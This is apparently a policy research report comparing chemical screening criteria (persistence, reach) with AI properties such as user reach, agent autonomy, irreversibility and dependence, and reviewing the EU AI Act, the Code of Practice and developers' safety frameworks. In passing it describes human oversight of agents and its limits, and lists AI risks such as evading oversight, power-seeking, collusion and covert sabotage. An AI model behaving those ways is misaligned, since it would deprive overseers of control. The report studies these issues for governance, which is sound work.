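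The study rejects easier measures such as download counts, search volumes and news coverage, which show that a model is popular but not how many people in the EU used it last month. Surveys would be expensive, and people seldom know which version of a model they are using.

There would be two thresholds:

- The reporting threshold decides which companies have to report. It would depend on how many people use any of a company's models. Röttger and colleagues expect a figure in the thousands, which would cover hundreds of companies.
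- The trigger decides when a model's reach becomes a relevant factor in its systemic risk. It would depend on the model's users across all companies, and might be in the millions.

Both figures are provisional, because nobody outside the companies knows how many users each model has. The study suggests collecting reports for several months before finalizing the thresholds.

A reporting threshold could miss many users if they are spread across small providers. Suppose the threshold is 5,000 users, and 1,000 firms each offer the same open model to 3,000 people. Three million people would use the model, but no firm would have to report it. Röttger and colleagues expect a few large providers to serve most users, in which case the threshold would miss few people. They also leave out people who run a model on their own computers, because they think there are too few to affect the totals.

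In their view, reach brings risks that are widespread but less severe than those from the most capable models. They worry mainly about bias, such as a model favouring one side in politics, repeating stereotypes about women, or misleading people about climate change. A single slanted answer does little, but millions could shift what a society believes, even if the model is not very advanced. They consider it almost certain that such harm is already happening, but do not find it plausible that reach alone could cause a catastrophe.

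That conclusion follows partly from the risks the study chose to consider, which exist only when a model is widely used. An amplifier also increases risks that exist at a small scale. Suppose one user in a million would use a certain model to attempt a serious attack. With 10,000 users, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 1%. With a million users it is 63%, and with 10 million it is almost 100%. Reach makes such an attempt more likely without causing it, so it passes the first part of the test for rare, severe harms as well as for common, mild ones.

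The study also leaves out models used in critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare and finance. If 40 engineers use a model to run a power grid, its reach is 40, although a mistake could affect millions. A regulator who relied on the count would rank that model near the bottom. Tonnage has a similar weakness, because it does not show where a chemical goes.

Reach also differs from tonnage in two ways that affect measurement. A manufacturer knows roughly how much of a chemical it plans to make, but it is hard to predict whether a new model will gain millions of users within weeks or hardly any. A persistent chemical also builds up even if yearly production stays the same, while a monthly user count shows only current use and leaves out the effects of earlier months.

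### Why autonomy resembles persistence

An autonomous system can keep making a mistake because nobody is checking, much as a persistent chemical keeps doing harm because nothing breaks it down. Suppose an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks, goes wrong on average once in 1,000 actions. After that, every action is faulty until a person checks the work and corrects it.

| A person checks after every | Faulty actions per 1,000, on average |
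|---|---|
| 10 actions | 5.5 |
| 100 actions | 49 |
| 1,000 actions | 368 |

An AI agent that is checked a tenth as often takes roughly seven to nine times as many faulty actions, whether it is sending invoices or adjusting doses of medicine. Total exposure to a chemical rises with its persistence in much the same way.

The match is loose because a chemical's half-life depends mostly on the molecule and its surroundings, while a company or user can quickly change how often an agent is checked. The calculation also assumes that each check finds the mistake.

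### Ability is not freedom

The time horizon, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the best-known figure that people read as a measure of autonomy. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR timed people with relevant expertise doing the tasks, then gave the tasks to models.

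In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. This means that the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person that long. When models succeed, they are usually much faster than a person. METR rejects the interpretation that the model can work alone for almost five hours, both in that source and in the questions and answers of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

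Other researchers use "autonomy" to mean ability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex task it can reliably complete without help.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

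A time horizon therefore indicates how much autonomy a system might be able to use, but not how much anyone has given it. Greater ability could also qualify as an amplifier, because it may increase many kinds of harm and METR can measure it before release. But a regulator who used ability in place of autonomy would rank a closely supervised system above a less capable one that runs without supervision.

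### Levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues measure autonomy by what is left for the user to do.

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks the user for preferences and advice |
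| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only in specified situations, such as risky steps |
| 5 | Observer | The user can only watch |

For example, a user might ask an agent for help understanding the economic effects of generative AI. At level 1, the user searches for reports and the agent summarises them when asked. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and does the data analysis. At level 3, the agent does the research and the user comments on it, but may have no way to take over directly. The model and its tools are the same at all three levels.

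*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to describe 30 widely used agents available at the end of 2025 and applied these levels to them. Chat assistants mostly operated at levels 1 to 3, and agents that control a web browser at levels 4 to 5. Business agents often ran at levels 3 to 5 once a company had set them up, starting work automatically when, for instance, an email arrived.

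Assigning the levels required no knowledge of any harm, so they pass the second part of the test. But a single product can cover most of the scale, with ordinary chat at level 1 and a research mode at levels 3 to 5. The team did not test the products, so the levels reflect what companies publish about them.

The scales are also hard to compare. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts its scale from the levels used for self-driving cars. The scale runs from 0, where a system can act only as its user dictates, to 5, where it can do everything without oversight. Staufer and colleagues treat level 3 on that scale as equal to level 2 on Feng's. A rule that applied "from level 3" would therefore cover different systems depending on the scale used.

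Several groups have still adopted or proposed such levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng's levels to help companies sort their own agents by risk. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes a similar scale for deciding who is liable for damage.

### Counting actions

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, IBM researcher Osogami (2025) proposes a number instead of a level, the maximum number of actions an agent may take in a row before a person has to step in. Developers can exclude obviously dangerous actions one by one, but they cannot be sure that a sequence of thousands of harmless-looking actions is safe.

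The limit would rise step by step. If there is enough evidence that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, agents may take T actions in a row. Osogami suggests that developers could submit three things to a regulator:

- a list of the actions the agent may take by itself
- the longest sequence it may carry out without a person, and how the developer counts the actions
- evidence that shorter sequences are safe

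Osogami prefers this to monitoring the agent's surroundings because nobody can fully observe the open-ended environments in which agents work, or list every change that might lead to disaster. An agent's own actions are easy to record. The measure is therefore not tied to any particular hazard, although he is concerned about extreme outcomes such as human extinction.

He concedes that length is not a direct measure of risk, but argues that a longer limit allows more sequences, including more dangerous ones. The number of sequences also makes the evidence hard to collect. With 20 permitted actions, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five actions and about 10 trillion of ten. A developer could test only a tiny sample, so the evidence would never cover all the shorter sequences.

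The count also depends on what qualifies as one action. Osogami would ignore internal reasoning steps and might count only actions with outside effects, such as a request to another program. But an agent can write a short program that deletes 10,000 files and run it with one command. Developers who define for themselves what qualifies as one action could keep an agent under its limit without changing what it does.

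Agents that work together pose a further problem, because one may continue where another stopped. Osogami would count their actions jointly, but he has no solution for agents that contribute to the same result without coordinating.

Two other proposals measure autonomy at different times. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* describes a way to score the code that runs an agent without starting the agent. This avoids the risks of a live test, but it cannot show what users will later allow. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) combines an agent's initiative and its control over decisions into one score. Developers would keep calculating this score while the agent works, because the agent may not stay in the range it was tuned to during development.

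### How much freedom people give agents

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, and nearly a million actions by agents its customers built.

The median stretch of work, from the start of a task to the next stop, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in 1,000 exceeds, nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. This growth was smooth across model releases, so greater ability was probably not the only cause. Anthropic concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

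Running time is an imperfect measure, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model finishes sooner, so the same work looks less autonomous. The company therefore also looked at how people supervise the agent:

- New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%.
- Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of stretches of work, and more experienced users in about 9%.
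- Among the agents that customers had built, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

The first two figures suggest that experienced users still supervise, but by intervening when something looks wrong rather than approving each step. The third is less reassuring, because people were less involved in the harder tasks. All of these figures come from one company, which used its own model to classify most of the data.

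The kind of task is a poor guide to how much autonomy an agent has, so a regulator could not infer autonomy from a product's stated purpose. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities. Even for testing software, 12% supervised the agent closely, and even for planning, 13% let it work independently.

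People can also check less than a formal approval step implies. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a trial, paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check stopped 89%. Anthropic then replaced most approval requests with the automated check for many subscribers in August 2026.

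These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but they show why autonomy can increase while harm decreases. The change reduced human checks on the agent but may have made each action safer. Autonomy amplifies harm only if other safeguards stay the same, so a regulator would have to record those safeguards too. The change also made one of Anthropic's own findings out of date within six months, because users in the earlier study had to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

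### Withdrawing a model

Whether anyone can withdraw a model depends mainly on who holds its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. A hosted model's weights stay on computers that the developer or its partners control, and users send requests over the internet. If the developer finds a serious fault, it can repair the model or switch it off for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. It can remove the download page and release a corrected version, but it cannot delete or repair the copies people already have.

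Whether a developer publishes a model's weights is the closest match to persistence, because it determines how long exposure continues after people discover the harm. It is also easy to assess in advance, because the developer decides before anyone outside can use the weights. Publishing them can multiply any kind of harm.

A yes or no doesn't show how long people keep using a model. Röttger and colleagues propose monthly reports that could provide some of this information, although they did not design the reports for this purpose. Suppose a developer stops supporting an open model with 10 million users, and the number of users then halves every year. After three years, 1.25 million people would still be using it. Total use after the developer withdrew support would be 10 million × 1/ln 2, or about 14 million user-years. For a hosted model that the developer switches off the same day, the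 total would be close to zero.

But the reports would miss people who run a copy on their own computers. That hardly affects an estimate of total use, but it matters a great deal for an estimate of misuse, because someone planning a crime has good reason to keep a private copy.

Unlike chemicals, model weights don't degrade, and people can make a million new copies from one that remains, whereas the stock of a banned chemical can only shrink. But weights do nothing until someone runs them, and people may abandon an old model when a better one appears. A model's "half-life" would therefore measure its popularity more than any physical property.

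Stopping an agent that is already running is a separate problem. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their index. They found no documented way to do so for four agents that act autonomously. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop all its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. These figures are based on what companies document, so they don't establish whether the controls work.

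### Undoing its actions

Switching off an AI system does not reverse what it has already done. Similarly, vulture numbers in South Asia stayed low long after the drug that killed the birds had disappeared. For agents, reversibility depends on whether someone can restore deleted files, recover money or take back messages.

Anthropic's study measures irreversibility directly. In the sample of 998,481 actions by customers' agents, about 8,000 (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The measure counts a routine email the same as the permanent loss of medical records. Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test, so the true share may be different.

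The share passes both parts of the test, because an assessor can judge whether an action is reversible without knowing what harm it might do. But Anthropic could calculate it only after people started using the agents. Before release, an assessor could instead look at what an agent can affect.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents from E.0 to E.5, based on how much an agent can change and the kind of environment it works in. People can often reset everything in a simulated environment. In a mediated one, the agent affects the outside world only through people who act on its output. In a physical one, it acts on objects directly, and some effects may be permanent. An agent with almost complete control of a simulation scores E.3, the same as an agent that can make only limited changes in the physical world.

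Many current agents do not fit these categories well. An agent that deletes a company's live database is not working in a simulation, needs no person to carry out the deletion, and moves no physical object. It would help to add a category for direct action on real digital systems, graded by whether backups exist. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves suggest that a measure of reversibility could improve the scale.

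Computer scientists have also tried to define reversibility mathematically, in terms of which states of the world an agent could still reach after an action. An agent that smashes a vase can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. Osogami points out that such measures work only in simple settings, such as a small simulated grid, because they require observing the full state of the environment.

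### Depending on a system

A developer may have the technical means to switch off a hosted model in minutes but be unable to do so in practice because hospitals or payment systems have come to rely on it. The model is then hard to withdraw even though nobody has published its weights. PFAS present the same problem, since a ban becomes more expensive as more products need them. In both cases dependence grows with use, so low dependence at release is a poor guide to how hard withdrawal will be five years later.

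Dependence also differs from reach. Ten million people might use a chatbot for amusement and hardly miss it if it were withdrawn, while a thousand pharmacists might be unable to fill prescriptions without a model that checks for errors. Dependence does not require much autonomy either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) warns that people may rely too heavily on agents even near the bottom of one autonomy scale.

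The AI Agent Index provides indirect evidence about companies. Almost all of the 30 agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so a fault in one family, or its withdrawal, could affect many products at once. Nine of the agents explicitly let customers choose between models from different providers, which should make switching easier. An assessor could track both figures without knowing of any harm, but they describe only products, so they do not show whether staff can still do the work themselves.

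A more direct measure would be to switch a system off for a day and record how much work stops and how long it takes to recover. Organisations could do this before anything goes wrong, much as they test backup generators. The result would apply only to the organisation that ran the test, and a one-day trial would not show which skills people lose over several years.

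## Where AI laws and developers' policies already use such properties

The EU's AI Act already puts duties on some developers before anyone has identified a specific harm, but it selects them by how much computation went into training a model. The Act also lets the European Commission consider reach and autonomy when it assesses an individual model. Most other rules, including developers' own safety policies, start from named kinds of harm.

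### Training compute in the AI Act

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and reserves its strictest duties for providers of models "with systemic risk". These providers must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's current text of the law, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Developers often estimate this number as

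compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. As with the EU's vPvB class for chemicals, nobody has to show that the model could cause a particular harm.

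But compute does not amplify harm by itself. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, describes it as one of several approximations for what a model can do. That makes it more like the octanol-water coefficient, a cheap substitute for a test in fish, and it can mislead in a similar way. If a developer trains a small model on unpublished text that a large model wrote, the European Commission counts the compute used to write the text towards the small model's total, but not the compute used to train the large model. The small model may therefore learn much of what the large one can do and stay below the threshold.

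Providers can contest the presumption. They can present benchmark results to show that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones, or argue that it poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. Providers cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission treats these as a way to reduce a risk that still exists. A chemical company likewise cannot escape a PBT classification by fitting filters to its factory. However, evidence that a model is harmless could in principle rebut the presumption, whereas a vPvB substance keeps its classification even if toxicity tests are reassuring.

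The standard set by the most advanced models also rises as those models improve. Suppose a developer finishes a model in 2028 that is as capable as the best model of 2025. The Commission could accept that it lacks high-impact capabilities, although it can do all the harm the 2025 model could. Cutoffs for chemicals don't shift this way, so a chemical with a half-life of 200 days in soil counts as very persistent however long other chemicals last.

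California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, also uses compute to determine which developers it covers. It applies to those who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. The law separately lists the catastrophic risks that these developers must address, such as expert-level help with biological weapons or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

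### Annex XIII and the Commission's power to designate models

The Commission can still apply the strict duties to a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations by designating it. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider.

| Criteria in Annex XIII | Kind of property |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters; quality or size of the training data; training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training | Size |
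| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Partly a clue to specific hazards |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including the ability to learn new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Ability and autonomy |
| High impact on the EU market because of reach, which the law presumes at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Reach |
| Number of registered end users | Reach |

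Only the criterion for business users has a numerical threshold. It is low, at 10,000 of the EU's about 30 million businesses, or roughly one in 3,000. Passing it creates a presumption about the model's reach, but the Commission still decides whether to designate the model.

The annex does not specify a level of autonomy or rank the criteria. The Commission says in its answers to common questions that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". Its earlier *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists number of users, scalability and access to tools as examples of the criteria.

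The list does not include irreversibility. The closest the Act comes is a remark in Recital 111 that thresholds could take into account how a provider places a model on the market, which might cover the difference between open-weight and hosted models. Elsewhere, the Act exempts providers from some documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open licence and make no money from it, because openness helps research and already gives people information about the model. Under a persistence criterion, publication would be a reason for stricter rules, not lighter ones, since nobody can recall published weights. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

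It is also unclear whether the Commission could designate a model for its reach alone. Article 51 allows designation for "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and Recital 111 treats reach as an alternative to high capability. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider of a very popular but mediocre model could therefore argue that the model cannot pose a systemic risk, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

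Suppose a company sells a bookkeeping agent to 14,000 European businesses. The agent files tax returns and pays invoices without asking anyone, and training its model took 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The company has no duty to notify the Commission. For the model to receive the strict duties, the following has to happen under *Article 52*:

1. The Commission takes up the model on its own initiative, or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.
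2. It weighs the criteria in Annex XIII. Here the number of business users exceeds 10,000, and the agent's autonomy and tools also count in favour of designation.
3. If it designates the model, the duties begin when it informs the company.
4. After six months the company can ask for a reassessment, but it has to give new reasons that have arisen since the decision.

The panel can issue the kind of alert that Article 52 refers to only if it suspects a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission needs no such suspicion when it acts on its own initiative, so only that route would allow a hazard-agnostic screen, which picks out models by their general properties.

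The Commission does not appear to have used this power. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but none of its pages on the classification rules, the Code of Practice or enforcement names a designated model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which announced the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026, does not mention one either, and reports that the scientific panel of 60 independent experts had only recently met for the first time.

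More detailed criteria also seem some way off. Between September 2024 and June 2025, outside experts worked on methods for deciding when a model might pose systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). But *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports from an internal document that the Commission had given the rules on designation criteria low priority for the year. The most widely used models probably exceed the compute threshold anyway, so designation is less urgent except for models like the bookkeeping agent, which depend on it.

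### Reach and autonomy elsewhere in EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, already imposes some duties based on reach alone. The Commission designates a platform or search engine as "very large" once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The company must then assess and reduce systemic risks every year, and the Commission does not first have to show that the service has harmed anyone. An AI chatbot that includes a search engine could be covered, but most AI models are not online platforms.

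The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems also use general properties. These rules apply to AI with particular uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications. Article 7 lets the Commission add to the list and sets out factors it must consider, including how widely a system is used, how autonomously it acts, how much people depend on its results, and how easily people can correct or reverse those results.

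This is the fullest list of amplifiers in the Act, but these factors alone do not determine whether a use is added to the high-risk list. A new use must also fall within one of eight areas, such as education or policing, and pose at least as much risk as uses already on the high-risk list. A highly autonomous system outside those areas would not be added.

Once a system is on the list, its autonomy affects how strict the rules are, because human oversight must be in proportion to the system's risk, level of autonomy and context of use. After a postponement in 2026, these requirements apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

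### The Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers to assess systemic risks but gives little detail on how. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts prepared and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out a procedure. The code is voluntary, but providers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Meta. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers systemic risk.

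Appendix 1.2 of that chapter lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and this impact can spread at scale. Six more characteristics contribute to a finding of systemic risk.

| Contributing characteristic | What it means |
|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows with the model's capabilities or emerges among the most advanced models |
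| Reach-dependent | The risk grows with the model's reach |
| High velocity | Harm may arrive faster than anyone can respond |
| Compounding or cascading | The risk can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | The changes are permanent, or take extraordinary effort, resources or time to undo |
| Asymmetric impact | A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm |

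The list includes both reach and irreversibility, but as characteristics of a risk. A provider must identify a risk before it can ask whether that risk grows with reach, so the list cannot replace the search for specific harms.

Appendix 1.3 is closer to a screen of the model itself. It lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk and says there may be others.

| Group | Sources listed |
|---|---|
| Capabilities (14) | Offensive cyber; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other weapons; persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights; manipulation, persuasion or deception; autonomous operation; learning new tasks; long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategy; reasoning about itself; evading human oversight; replicating or improving itself, or changing its environment; automating AI research; handling several kinds of input and output; using tools; controlling physical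 systems |
| Propensities (10) | Misalignment with human intent; misalignment with human values; a tendency to use capabilities harmfully; making things up, misinforming or obscuring sources; discriminatory bias; unreliability; disregard for the law; harmful resistance to changed goals, or power-seeking; collusion with other AI systems; conflict or failed coordination with them |
| Affordances and context (13) | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; scalability; release and distribution strategy; level of human oversight; ease of removing guardrails; ease of theft or leakage; weak infrastructure security; number of business and end users; balance between attack and defence; vulnerability of the surroundings it affects; poor explainability or transparency; interaction with other AI; inappropriate use |

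Only the first four capabilities in the table refer to a kind of harm. The other entries include reach, several forms of autonomy, and the release strategy, which determines whether the provider can still withdraw the model.

A signatory first lists risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It then uses Appendices 1.2 and 1.3 to decide which of these risks are systemic. It must always add four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each resulting risk, it must work out how the harm could happen, test the model, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and reduce it where necessary.

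If the bookkeeping agent's provider signed the code and its model were designated, the provider would have to consider its 14,000 customers and the agent's freedom to move money. It might identify a risk that one error empties thousands of company accounts. But if it could think of no plausible risk, those properties alone would not oblige it to limit the agent or check it more often. It would still have to look for risks beyond the four named ones, which a fixed list of hazards would not require.

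General properties have a more direct effect on testing. Signatories have to test a model with tools and software similar to those that users will have, so an agent needs a more realistic test than a plain chatbot. They can skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one with acceptable risks. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. The ability to spend money could be such a difference, even if both models had identical scores.

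Signatories also set their own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that providers still partly define what "safe" means and do not have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing, and proposes a public taxonomy to make those choices visible. The taxonomy would also help with general properties, because two providers can both say they considered autonomy but give it very different weight. The Commission can demand documents and run its own evaluations, but the code contains no figure for autonomy or reach to compare its findings with.

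### Developers' own categories

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

OpenAI chose these areas using five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI therefore considers whether the damage would be irreversible when it decides which hazards to test for, but the criteria don't cover whether it could withdraw the model.

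The first criterion, plausibility, rules out a hazard-agnostic screen because it requires a causal pathway that somebody can describe. CFCs would not have met it in 1973, because nobody had yet proposed how they could damage the ozone layer. A harm must also be measurable, which makes sense for a company that has to build a test, but excludes dangers that nobody knows how to test for.

OpenAI puts "long-range autonomy" in a second group of areas, which it studies without setting levels that require safeguards. It wants to know whether a model could carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomy matters here because it could lead to a harm that OpenAI already tracks.

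The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure. Its thresholds cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research, and it has a separate approach to models that might undermine human control.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, also covers chemical and biological weapons and automated research. But it describes one further threat largely in general terms, as AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue goals on their own and hide what they are doing. Reliance, access and autonomy are close to amplifiers, but the policy uses them to identify a particular danger, sabotage by the AI system. A heavily used system that could neither pursue goals on its own nor hide its actions would not qualify.

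Irreversibility can also affect a decision to release a model. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, because it could not take the weights back and others could retrain them. It concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" capability level in either area. This test was harder than before, but it covered the same named hazards.

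The table shows what a general property can do under each instrument.

| Instrument | General property | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51 | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations | Triggers duties by itself, unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | Reach, autonomy, scalability, access to tools | Can lead to duties, but only if the Commission designates the model |
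| AI Act, additions to the high-risk list | Extent of use, autonomy, dependence, reversibility | Helps set priorities among uses in eight areas |
| AI Act, human oversight of high-risk systems | Autonomy | Adds weight to a listed use |
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Triggers duties by itself, for platforms and search engines |
| California's frontier AI law | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations | Triggers duties by itself; larger companies must also address named risks |
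| Code of Practice, Appendices 1.2 and 1.3 | Reach, autonomy, scalability, irreversibility, release strategy | Adds weight to a risk that the provider has identified |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Irreversibility of the damage; long-range autonomy | Sets priorities for choosing and studying hazards |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | None with a threshold of its own | Named hazards decide |
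| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Reliance, access, autonomy | Adds weight to a named hazard, sabotage |

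## Whether the reasoning carries over from chemicals to AI

Several writers have compared AI with asbestos, plastics or PFAS, all of which spread widely before governments dealt with the damage. Most of these writers want governments to act before AI is everywhere. None proposes a screen for AI like the one for persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) chemicals, and nobody else appears to have published one. We therefore have to piece together the case for such a screen before we can judge it.

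### Asbestos, plastics and forever chemicals

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, has compared machine learning to asbestos since at least 2019. He told the Berkman Klein Center (2019), the internet research centre he co-founded, that machine learning is everywhere although nobody explicitly installed it, and that people may regret it only when it is too late to remove it all. In The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions* (2023), he gave the example of an airline's online agent, where he cannot tell how much of the conversation comes from a person rather than a model.

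In the podcast interview *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), Zittrain extended the comparison to agents. Nobody keeps an inventory of where models are in use or who set them up, so if a fault appears, nobody will know where to look. He also compared agents that keep running after their owners lose interest to space junk, which collides with other junk and makes more of it. Junk that multiplies is a worse problem than a persistent chemical, whose stock can only shrink after a ban.

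Cory Doctorow's *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (Pluralistic, 2026) makes a narrower complaint, comparing AI-written code to asbestos that companies are putting in their walls. Companies value AI because it produces far more code than programmers do, but Doctorow considers all that code a liability.

Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* is about ubiquity. The first fully synthetic plastic appeared in 1907, scientists noticed plastic debris in the Sargasso Sea in 1972, and plastic particles are now in the Mariana Trench and in human blood. The article recommends rules graded by risk, like those of the EU's AI Act, and public education, since almost 65% of Americans do not recognise when they are using AI. It also recommends that regulation separate valuable uses from frivolous ones, which resembles the essential-use test for chemicals. But plastics are a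 problem mainly because people make so much of them and they last so long, and rules graded by the risk of each use would not limit production or persistence.

The fullest comparison is Miranda Bogen's 2026 essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, published in the newsletter *Elicitation*. Reletter's directory page for the newsletter lists her as chief technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology. Bogen writes that DuPont toxicologists linked PFAS to enlarged livers in rats around 1961, and that the company suppressed the evidence while the chemicals spread into raincoats, food packaging and blood. She expects some harms of AI to build up similarly, at low doses that nobody can yet measure. A hiring system that rejects an applicant outright is easy to catch, but one that always ranks certain applicants a little lower may do as much damage over time.

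Bogen draws on how American agencies learned to assess chemicals and radiation. Persistence plays little part in her argument, despite the paper's title. In the 1970s, several agencies produced very different risk estimates from the same studies, and companies and campaigners both sued. The National Academy of Sciences responded in 1983 with a report known as the Red Book. The Academy divided risk assessment into four stages (identifying the hazard, relating dose to response, estimating exposure and characterising the risk) and told agencies to keep these stages separate from deciding what to do. Bogen wants the same separation for AI, because a developer's choice of test can determine in advance whether a model looks fit for release.

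Her four stages start by identifying a hazard, so they are a version of the ordinary calculation that the PBT rules were written to avoid. The essay supports better measurement of AI's harms more than it supports a screen that skips that measurement. Its warning that whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions still applies to any screen.

### Putting the argument together

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* had already extended the reasoning beyond chemicals in 2001. It drew on cases in which action came late, including asbestos, PCBs, CFCs, mad cow disease and collapsing fish stocks. It concluded that screening chemicals for persistence and bioaccumulation would probably make later surprises smaller and less serious. It noted that antibiotic resistance is also long-lasting and that a fish stock may never recover from a crash. It recommended that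 any appraisal consider how reversible an action is and how widely its effects could spread.

The agency also distinguished harms that nobody knows about, such as the damage from CFCs before 1974, from harms that somebody knows about but the decision-makers do not. Bogen describes the second kind at DuPont. A hazard-agnostic screen helps with both, provided the company cannot also hide the chemical's half-life.

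Applied to AI, the argument would be that developers test for the harms they can name, and some harms will not be on the list. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) similarly criticizes AI regulation for resting on the assumption that people can identify and enumerate the harms. Reach, autonomy and irreversibility increase the total harm, whatever it turns out to be, and people can at least estimate them in advance. On this argument, when they are high, a developer or regulator should need less evidence of danger before holding a system back.

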